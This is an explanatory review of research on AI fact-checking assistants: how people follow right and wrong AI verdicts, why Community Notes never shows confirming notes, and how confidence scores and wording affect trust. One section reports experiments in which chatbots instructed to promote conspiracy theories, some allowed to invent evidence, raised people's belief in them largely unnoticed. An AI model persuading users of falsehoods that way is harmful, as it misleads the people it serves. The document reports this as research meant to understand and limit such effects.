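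The result for the older model depends heavily on how people interpret an uncertain answer. In the second study, "Unverifiable" slightly raised trust in true headlines. With that study's figures, the older model's verdicts would leave trust in true headlines almost unchanged.

Better verdicts do not fully explain why the 2023 and 2026 results differ. When ChatGPT 3.5 correctly called a headline false in 2023, belief did not clearly change, while the same correct verdict in 2026 lowered trust by about 0.8 points. The question format may be part of the reason. Someone who moves from mild to strong distrust changes their rating on a five-point scale but still answers "no" when asked whether a headline is accurate. Participants in 2023 also had to judge 40 headlines and may have skimmed the checks.

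*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them misinformation. Checking a claim through a live chat may therefore strengthen the effect of wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

### Explanations that convince when they are wrong

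In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at why people accept wrong answers. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as deceptive as possible. One group saw only the claims. For each claim, the other four groups also saw either ten relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

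The single explanation had the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly when that explanation was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | Claims where the explanation was right | Claims where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
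| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Wrong AI explanations made people less accurate than having no help or guessing. Many said the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and simply trusted it. Having the AI argue both sides protected people from wrong answers, but they had to decide which explanation to believe and lost much of the benefit of correct ones.

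Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% with neither. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. In the table, people's accuracy was 8 points higher with the explanation than with the passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations would help more than passages if they were right more than about 70% of the time. If a model was right 90% of the time and people trusted it to the same extent, they would be about 5 points more accurate with its explanations than with the passages.

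People might trust a better model more and also have fewer ways to catch its errors. Among people who saw only the explanation and rejected a wrong verdict, 41% had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation said a claim about where a man had died and been buried was false, then gave details that supported the claim. If newer models make such obvious mistakes less often, their remaining mistakes will be harder to spot.

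The experiment was small, with 16 people in each group. It showed that people rely too much on wrong explanations, but because the results do not separate true claims from false ones, they do not show whether this leads people more often to reject true claims or to accept false ones.

### When the assistant argues its case

A longer conversation can change even firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to persuade each person that the theory was wrong, and gave it the person's description so that it could answer their own reasons instead of giving a standard rebuttal. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something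 else.

In the original analysis, the conversation with the AI lowered belief on a 0-to-100 scale by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was still present two months later. It was smaller, but still present, among people who considered the theory very important to their view of the world.

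These exact figures need some caution. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026 they released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

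Other experiments suggest that the effect does not depend much on the setting:

- *Fresh events.* Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the approach on conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. An earlier preprint of the study puts the number of participants at 789 and says that the experiment took place within days of the event.
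- *Who seems to be talking.* Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human.
- *The style of conversation.* *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation. The effect held up across most of them.
- *Prejudice.* Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report a similar result for beliefs with a long history in anti-Jewish prejudice.

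The control group also helps interpret He and colleagues' results. Its members rated the same belief twice, and their average rating fell by only 1% in the first experiment and 3% in the second. So rating a claim again seems to change little by itself, although trust in a headline may be less stable than belief in a conspiracy theory.

#### The same persuasion in the other direction

The AI in these experiments argued for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it argues for a conspiracy theory. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly instructed the AI to argue for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and classified 91% as false and 2% as true.

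The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100. In all but the third row, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
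| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most of the models could raise belief about as well as they could lower it. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against a theory when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

People had little sense that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the AI as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. The researchers think these conversations persuade people by supplying many apparent facts, which they can't check while talking.

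Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two thirds less effective at promoting theories, without clearly weakening its debunking. This was partly because it ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. It remained partly effective at promoting theories because true facts can mislead when someone selects them carefully or leaves out context. An assistant could unintentionally mislead people in a similar way if its search returned only evidence for one side.

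The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI debunked their theory, but only 7% did when it promoted one. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to about 6 points below its starting level. People were also reluctant to spread what the AI had talked them into. In the fourth experiment, debunking cut the share who would post in favor of their theory by 24 points, while promotion raised it by at most about 9 points with any model.

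These were deliberate attempts to mislead, which an ordinary fact-checking assistant is not instructed to do. But if it reaches a wrong verdict and defends it with a confident list of facts, its users may be no more likely to notice the error. Nearly all the theories were false, so doubting everything would look like a success, as in NPR's test of chatbots.

### Which findings apply to current assistants?

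The finding that AI checks fail to improve discernment is based on verdicts that ChatGPT 3.5 gave in 2023, when it could rarely confirm true news, so it is weak evidence about current assistants. An assistant that uses search and judges most true and false claims correctly will probably improve its users' judgement of the claims it checks.

People seem ready to follow wrong verdicts from newer models as well as older ones. They did so with GPT-3.5 in both 2023 experiments and again with GPT-5.1, despite large differences in method. In all three experiments that separated true headlines from false ones, people lost belief or trust in true headlines that the AI had called false. A lower error rate makes this less frequent, but it doesn't protect the people who still receive a wrong verdict.

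The evidence on uncertain answers is much less consistent. Belief in false headlines rose after ChatGPT 3.5 expressed uncertainty, but trust in them fell after GPT-5.1 called them unverifiable. Users may have interpreted the two answers differently. An assistant's lack of information is no reason to doubt a claim, but a search that finds nothing is at least a weak reason.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. He and colleagues tested a current model on true and false headlines but had no control group. The conspiracy experiments assigned people at random, but almost all of their claims were false. Their chatbot was also instructed to consult fact-checking sites, which a general assistant may not do. A better estimate would come from a randomized experiment that tests an ordinary searching assistant on true and false claims and includes a group that receives no check.

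## Should an assistant confirm true claims as well as flag false ones?

An assistant should confirm a true claim when it has good evidence for it. Grok rated as true about half the posts that people on X asked it to check in early 2026, yet X's crowd-written notes never confirm a post and professional fact-checkers seldom do. Experiments suggest that confirmation makes people more willing to believe true claims, although the study with the longest follow-up has a weak design. The main risks are confirming something false and confirming a true statement that leaves out something important.

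### What people ask Grok to check

Wack and Warren studied public replies in which someone tagged Grok and used a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". They collected a random tenth of these replies from January and February 2026, which gave them 47,899 requests. They dropped requests about deleted posts and about posts that were themselves replies, which Community Notes rarely covers. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts.

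Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, coded the verdict in each of Grok's answers as true, false, mixed or declined. In a check on 100 answers, its codes matched each of two human coders' at least 95% of the time when both the model and the coder used "true" or "false". It used "mixed" more often than the human coders did. If a post drew several requests, Wack and Warren used Grok's first true or false verdict.

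Among the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. Of the 19,042 posts rated true or false, 51.4% were rated true. That share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate.

Because these are Grok's verdicts, the 51.4% describes what Grok told people, which may differ from the share of posts that were accurate. Wack and Warren estimated the accurate share from the sample of verdicts that they had Perplexity check. For this they counted requests instead of posts, which lowers Grok's "true" share to 46.9% because false posts drew more requests each. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and disagreed with 20.2% of the "false" ones, so the estimate is

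0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202 = 0.502

or 50.2%, with a 95% interval from 46.3% to 54.3%. It stays close to half because Grok's mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel out. Mistakes that both models make could still distort it. For example, if 30% of Grok's "true" verdicts were wrong but only 10% of its "false" ones, about 41% of the posts would be accurate.

Requests also don't always express doubt. Claude classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or not really asking for a check, such as when someone tags Grok to mock the poster. Excluding these raises the share of posts judged true to 53.2%. Some sincere users may have already believed the post and wanted support. The sample covers one chatbot on one platform for two months.

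Even so, these requests contain far more falsehoods than ordinary news does. About half of the claims here are false, compared with 11% to 21% of the claims checked by the user in the earlier example, whose feed was 5% false. People on X may see more false posts, or may ask mainly about the most doubtful ones. If 20% of that user's feed were false, and they checked every claim at least half a standard deviation below the midpoint of convincingness, about 45% of the checked claims would be false.

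When about half the claims people ask about are true, an assistant has no reason to start from suspicion. If confirming a false claim is as harmful as flagging a true one, the assistant should require equally strong evidence to call a claim true or false. An assistant that could only flag falsehoods would have nothing useful to tell people about the true half.

### Why Community Notes never confirms a post

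A volunteer who writes a Community Note marks the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and links to sources. Other volunteers rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X does not simply count these ratings, because one political side could then outvote the other. Its algorithm uses matrix factorization, which in its basic form predicts each rating as

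rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and iₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from people's ratings of other notes. If only one side likes a note, this term explains most of its good ratings and iₙ stays low. A note needs a high iₙ to earn "Helpful" status, and X displays only notes with that status.

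A note that marks a post "not misleading" cannot become visible to ordinary readers, no matter how many good ratings it gets. Wack and Warren examined the scoring code as of August 2026 and found that both rules for promoting a note to display exclude such notes. The rules for rejecting notes also apply to them, so volunteers can still vote them down.

X stopped giving confirming notes a status in March 2022, explaining that raters often felt the post didn't need a note. This explanation is not very convincing, because in 2022 raters gave "not needed" as a reason in 11.2% of their "Not Helpful" ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for notes calling a post misleading. X later resumed rating confirming notes but never restored "Helpful" status, although its documentation says it plans to.

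X displayed a note on only 968 (3.3%) of the 29,294 posts that people asked Grok about. Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in this group, but X displayed none of them. The table compares posts that Grok rated true with those it rated false.

| | Grok judged true | Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,785 | 9,257 |
| Contributors wrote a note of any kind | 10.4% | 25.7% |
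| X displayed a note calling the post misleading | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Contributors wrote a confirming note | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| X displayed a confirming note | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row is a reason not to simply remove the filter. Contributors were slightly more likely to confirm a post that Grok had judged false than one it had judged true. Raters did not seem to correct for this. They marked confirming notes "Helpful" 62.2% of the time on posts judged false and 58.6% on posts judged true. Grok may have been wrong about some of these posts, and controversial posts probably attract notes of both kinds. X's algorithm might also separate good confirmations from bad ones better than these raw percentages suggest. But without a test, it is unclear how many of the hidden notes should be shown.

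### What professional fact-checkers publish

Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rate a claim true or mostly true. They also analyzed a database of English-language checks by 39 organizations and found that 8% of verdicts were "true". That share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

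This mostly reflects which claims the organizations choose to check. A fact-checker with limited time has good reason to pick a viral falsehood over an accurate report that some people doubt. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, is the exception, and it rated the claim true in 73.7% of its checks in the database.

Published fact-checks seldom cover accurate claims, so an assistant that relies on them will find plenty of help in rejecting false claims but little in confirming true ones. It has to look for confirmation in original documents, official data or independent news reports. It should not treat the lack of a fact-check as a sign that a claim is false.

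### How labelling some falsehoods makes others seem true

Flagging only false claims can mislead people about unflagged claims. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue that readers who see warnings on some headlines may assume that headlines without warnings have passed a check.

This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a share p of headlines is true, and fact-checkers examine a share k of all headlines, make no mistakes and label every falsehood they find. The unlabelled headlines are then all the true ones plus the false ones that nobody has checked, so

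P(true, given no label) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − k)]

If half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers check three quarters of them but label only the false ones, an unlabelled headline has an 80% chance of being true. If they check only 5%, the chance is 51%, so the lack of a label is almost no evidence that a headline is true. If they also label the true headlines they check, an unlabelled headline is no more likely to be true than any other, because the lack of a label only means that nobody has checked it.

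Pennycook and colleagues first tested this on 5,271 Americans in 2017, using 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw half the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the label Facebook used at the time, while a control group saw no tags. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tagged headlines got an average accuracy rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the control group. The group that saw tags also rated untagged headlines as more accurate than the control group did, at 0.229 versus 0.220 for false headlines and 0.542 versus 0.530 for true ones. The effect was real but very small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag.

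The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Participants learned that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. One group saw a large "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and another also saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true ones. The table gives the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
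|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| False, unstamped | 29.8 | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0 |
| True, unstamped | 40.9 | 44.5 | 35.2 |

People who saw only "FALSE" stamps became more willing to share the false headlines that were left unstamped. Of these people, 38.3% said they thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps. By these figures, warnings would increase the overall sharing of false headlines if fewer than about a third of those headlines carried one.

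The "TRUE" stamps removed the effect but also made people less willing to share true headlines without a stamp. If the percentages in the last column stayed the same, the stamps would have to cover more than about 53% of true headlines to increase overall sharing of them. This reluctance would probably be weaker if readers knew that most headlines had not been checked. Still, a platform that confirms a small selection of true stories could cast some doubt on the others.

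An assistant that answers on request mostly avoids both problems, because users know which claims they asked about and have no reason to infer anything from its silence on the rest. Grok's answers are public, so other people could draw such inferences, but *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges from 2025 and found that the answers typically reached only small audiences.

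If a user pastes in an article with five claims and the assistant corrects only one, the user may still assume that it checked the other four and found them true. The assistant should confirm the claims it has verified and list any it has not checked. The problem is greater for a tool that automatically flags false posts in a feed, because it works just like the stamps.

### Does confirming true claims work?

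People trusted true headlines more after He and colleagues' chatbot confirmed them. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, looked at whether this benefit lasts. Shortly before the 2024 Olympics, people in the United States, France and South Africa rated three true and three false posts about the Games. After each rating, they saw a fact-check that gave the answer and its source. About three weeks later, after the Games, roughly 600 of them rated the same posts again, along with six new ones.

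The average rating of the confirmed posts improved from 3.13 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), a large change of 0.71 standard deviations. New true posts averaged 3.40, so the confirmed posts were also rated more accurate than these by a large margin, 0.91 standard deviations. The debunked posts averaged 3.86 and new false ones 3.79, so the debunking had almost no remaining effect. If these results are right, the effects of confirmations last much better than those of corrections.

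However, the comparison is weaker for true posts than for false ones. The researchers randomly assigned which false posts people saw first, but everyone saw the same three true posts, originally included as filler. Those three may have been easier to believe than the new true posts. People may also have learned from following the Games that a claim about the Olympics was true. Comparing old posts with new ones doesn't rule out familiarity as the explanation, although Wack and colleagues argue that it does. People had seen only the old posts before, and repetition alone can make a statement seem truer. A better test would include true posts that people saw twice without a fact-check.

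Confirmations also appeal to people more than corrections do. Aruguete, Batista and colleagues (2024), in *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, showed 9,512 people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia a post about a COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a post confirming that the vaccine was effective, and others saw one rejecting the claim that it was not effective. Engagement was 13 to 18 percentage points higher for the confirmation. In Argentina, it was 37.1%, compared with 18.9% for the correction. People who saw the confirmation also reported more optimism and less anger.

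Most of the extra engagement was likes, and sharing clearly increased only in Argentina. The second version also contained a double negative, which may have put people off, although the researchers found no sign that it was harder to process. They did not measure whether either version changed what people believed.

Teaching people to recognize reliable news seems to help too. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) tested this with 3,919 Americans in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media*. Some participants read tips encouraging skepticism, others read tips encouraging trust in reliable news, and others read a mixture. All three versions improved discernment. The trust tips increased acceptance of true news, the skeptical tips reduced acceptance of false news, and the mixture did both. The trust tips also raised trust in traditional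 media. The tips were general lessons, not verdicts on particular claims, but the results suggest that encouraging people to believe reliable news need not make them gullible.

### When a confirmation could do harm

An assistant that mistakenly confirms a false claim can make it more credible. Like a person, the assistant should need to be surer when a mistake would do more harm. If a mistaken confirmation does as much harm as a correct one does good, being more than 50% sure is enough. If it does ten times as much harm, the assistant should be at least 91% sure, and otherwise answer "unsure".

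If Perplexity's check was right, Grok was at least as reliable when it confirmed claims as when it refuted them, so the risk of error is no reason for Grok to only refute claims.

Mistaken corrections also do harm. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments with 6,621 people in Britain, Italy and Germany, who believed true posts less when ordinary users wrongly flagged them as false.

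The more serious problem is that labeling a claim "true" can hide missing context. Wack and Warren's figures may understate this problem, because they told Perplexity to count a post as accurate if its central claim held, even if context was missing. Some of the posts behind the 50.2% estimate could therefore have misled readers. One Community Note included the words "the core story is true" before correcting two details. In the earlier example of a person who died after vaccination, answering only "true" would confirm the death and might also seem to confirm that such deaths are common.

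The assistant can confirm that the person died and add how rare such deaths are. If it refused to confirm the death, users could conclude that the newspaper had invented it. Wack and Warren recommend testing whether confirmations raise belief in accurate claims without raising confidence in posts that mislead through context. None of the experiments described here tested that.

Confirming the obvious could also waste people's attention. If a feed labeled every accurate football score and weather report "TRUE", people would soon learn to ignore the label. This matters much less when someone has asked for a check, because the answer evidently wasn't obvious to them. A tool that adds labels without being asked could confirm only accurate posts that many people doubt, and X can already use the public requests to Grok to find such posts.

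## How should the answer be worded and presented?

An assistant should give a clear verdict on each part of a claim, quote the evidence beside it and explain why it is unsure about any part it leaves open. Explanations work somewhat better than flags alone. Confidence scores and general hedges do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that treats claims as false because it found no evidence about them will lead users to doubt true claims.

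### A flag or an explanation

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) asked 1,810 Americans to rate how misleading they found 36 posts, half of which were misleading. A control group saw only the posts. For the other groups, every misleading post carried a flag attributed to experts, a flag attributed to ordinary users, or a real Community Note explaining what was wrong. The table shows the differences from the control group, in percentage points of the rating scale.

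| Added to misleading posts | Misleading posts seemed more misleading by | Other posts seemed less misleading by | Average of the two | Trust in the check (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.59 |
| User flag | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.57 |
| Community Note | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 0.63 |

People trusted the notes most. They trusted user flags slightly less than expert flags, so they probably trusted the notes because of the explanations, not because ordinary users wrote them. Notes and expert flags did not differ significantly on the average of the two effects.

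However, much of the flags' benefit came from the implied truth effect described earlier, which helped here only because every misleading post had a flag. That effect doesn't arise when someone asks an assistant about a single claim, so the first column of results matters most. The notes did best in that column.

A follow-up experiment with 675 people suggests that the answer should include a verdict as well as an explanation. Adding an explicit "misleading" label to the notes improved discernment by another 1.7 points. Average trust in the notes did not change, although it rose by 2.5 points among Trump supporters and fell by 2.6 among Biden supporters. These results are a best case for explanations, because all the notes were correct and X users with differing views had already rated them helpful. Si and colleagues found that people also believe explanations that are wrong.

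#### Explaining with evidence or with warning signs

In the first of two Penn State studies from 2026, 291 Americans saw headlines in mock social media posts, with checks attributed to either an AI or human fact-checkers. Some checks cited information that contradicted the post, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no reason for calling it false (McVerry, 2026, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*).

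In *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants trusted the AI and the humans about equally. The study links trust to two opposing stereotypes: that machines are more objective and precise than people, and that they lack human judgement. Participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale wording and humans were better at comparing sources. They understood the evidence-based explanations better, but these also made them think more about machines lacking human judgement.

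An assistant should still use evidence, since many true stories also contain suspicious wording. The study's explanations were all for "false" verdicts, so it doesn't show how people respond when an AI confirms a claim.

Readers' politics may also affect how they respond to fact-checks. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study in which AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

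#### Putting the evidence where people will read it

In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links an AI gave them, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues note in *Show me the evidence* (2026). In their own study, they put two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, one click away. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both for every claim.

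Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of about 1 for telling good advice from bad. A written explanation did not significantly change how often they used the verdicts, but it reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence from 83% to between 55% and 57%.

The participants were paid and had up to five minutes per claim, so someone chatting on a phone would probably read less. An assistant can allow for this by quoting the decisive sentence in its answer. It should also name the source, because when the researchers hid the sources' names, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability instead.

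### What people make of a confidence score

An assistant can attach a confidence level to its verdict, such as "high confidence" or "85%". People say they want this, but they disagree about what the level means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans who regularly used AI. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, which would leave the user no reason to check.

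In June 2025, the same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one right or wrong chatbot answer about a physics calculation, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. For most participants, the answer came with a high or low level of confidence, which the researchers set independently of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, participants gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The effect of stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so low confidence made people doubt both. Expressing low confidence can improve discernment only if the assistant does so mainly when it is wrong.

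Participants' trust rose by 0.45 points when they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when they learned it was wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and suggest that assistants lean towards stating lower confidence. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak because participants trusted confident answers more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. Routinely understating confidence would also make people doubt right answers.

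A hedge is informative only if the assistant uses it selectively. Suppose 10% of an assistant's verdicts are wrong. If it adds "I may be mistaken" to every verdict, users learn nothing about which ones to check. If it hedges on only a fifth of its verdicts, and 30% of those are wrong compared with 5% of the rest, the hedged verdicts include 60% of its mistakes. Older models often failed to hedge the answers that were most likely to be wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty.

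Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve people's decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which scores matched people's trust to the AI's accuracy, but people still could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that the AI was unsure did not help them. The paper also reports that hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not make people more accurate.

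More detailed uncertainty markings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which showing uncertainty roughly word by word made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for each relation stated in the answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the markings felt like a substitute for checking.

### Four kinds of answer that assistants should keep apart

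A confidence score also doesn't show why the assistant is uncertain. Users should adjust their beliefs in very different ways depending on whether the answer is "I found no evidence", "the evidence conflicts", "this is too recent to settle" or "this is false".

Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true before the assistant searches. The table applies the likelihood ratio from the section on the right amount of doubt, using invented figures. For simplicity, the first three rows assume that a search never finds reliable reports of something that did not happen.

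| Result of the search | Assumption | Chance that the claim is true | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports of a supposed major event | If it had happened, a search would find reports 90% of the time | 29% | "I would expect wide coverage of this and found none, so it is probably false." |
| No reports of a supposed local event | If it had happened, a search would find reports 30% of the time | 74% | "I found no reports, but events like this often get no coverage online." |
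| No reports a few minutes after the supposed event | If it had happened, a search would find reports 5% of the time | 79% | "This is too recent to settle. Reports may appear within a few hours." |
| Two equally reliable sources disagree | Their evidence cancels out | 80% | "The police and the hospital give different accounts, and I can't tell which is right." |
| A reliable source contradicts the claim | This evidence is 50 times as likely if the claim is false | 7% | "This is false. The court record shows that the judge dismissed the case." |

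If 100 claims fell into each row, about 269 of the 500 would be true. If the assistant wrote "there is no reliable evidence for this" for all of them, a user who took that to mean "false" would reject all 269 true claims. If the assistant instead said "false" only in the last row, it would mislabel about 7 true claims.

In the experiments described earlier, people's belief sometimes rose after an unsure answer and sometimes fell, so the assistant should explain what its uncertainty means for the claim. If it says only "I found no reports", the user has to guess whether it should have found any.

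When the evidence conflicts, the assistant should explain the disagreement. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents CLUE, a method that finds passages that agree or conflict with the claim or with one another, then has the model use them to explain its uncertainty. Human raters found these explanations more helpful than ones written without that step. But when Warren and colleagues used the method in their experiment with 208 people, it did not help participants decide which verdicts to use, and some found the explanations confusing.

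One claim in that experiment stated that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The AI rated it "False" with 31% certainty, which a reader could easily take to mean that the claim was probably true. The CLUE explanation then listed phrases that matched or contradicted the claim and showed whether each made the AI more or less certain.

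The ordinary explanation for the same verdict was much clearer. It traced the claim to a misrepresented quotation. The original text said that a poorly placed windmill might never repay the energy used to build it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. From this, the user can tell which part of the claim is right and under what conditions.

Information about the sources can also help people weigh conflicting evidence. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a very small test in which four researchers judged 20 claims and often answered "unsure" when the evidence conflicted. Accurate background on the media sources improved their judgements, but background that was partly AI-generated tended to mislead them.

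### Offering a check or waiting for a request

Many people won't ask an assistant to check a post. A tool that flags posts automatically reaches these people, but it can also change how they see the posts it leaves unflagged. An assistant that waits for a request mostly avoids this problem.

In the second Penn State study, *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. The study found that people trusted the more conversational version more, because it made them think less about the limits of machines. This happened even with absurd answers, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

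McVerry describes four versions of the assistant. One showed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one required users to click a verification button before continuing, one made the button optional, and one had no verification. The icon did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When the button was optional, nearly half of users clicked it. A permanent disclaimer therefore seems of little use, and about half of users will skip an optional check.

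Every answer in the study was false, so the results don't show whether verification also makes people doubt correct answers, or whether a conversational style also makes people more likely to believe correct answers. The argument for a plainer style is that friendliness is not evidence, so it should not affect whether someone believes a claim.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

Assistants usually give a verdict and leave the user to accept or reject it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

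The researchers reanalysed ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes, predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, and judging the 40 headlines from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. To simulate the procedure, they combined the AI's answer with those of each possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI help.

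Independent judgement was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also beat advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews that people on their own detected barely better than chance.

The difference comes from how people handle disagreement. When the AI contradicted someone's own judgement and was right, that person adopted its answer 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct judgement 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. Independent judgement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

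The advantage depends on how accurate the AI is. If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. The third covers cases where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

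For people who are right 70% of the time, like the unaided user in the earlier example, and an AI that is right 77% of the time, the result is 81%, better than either alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the result is 87%, which is worse than following the AI. Following the AI becomes the better choice once its accuracy passes about 84%. If people treated the 90% AI's answers as advice, and switched to them as rarely as they did in these datasets, they would be right only 78% of the time.

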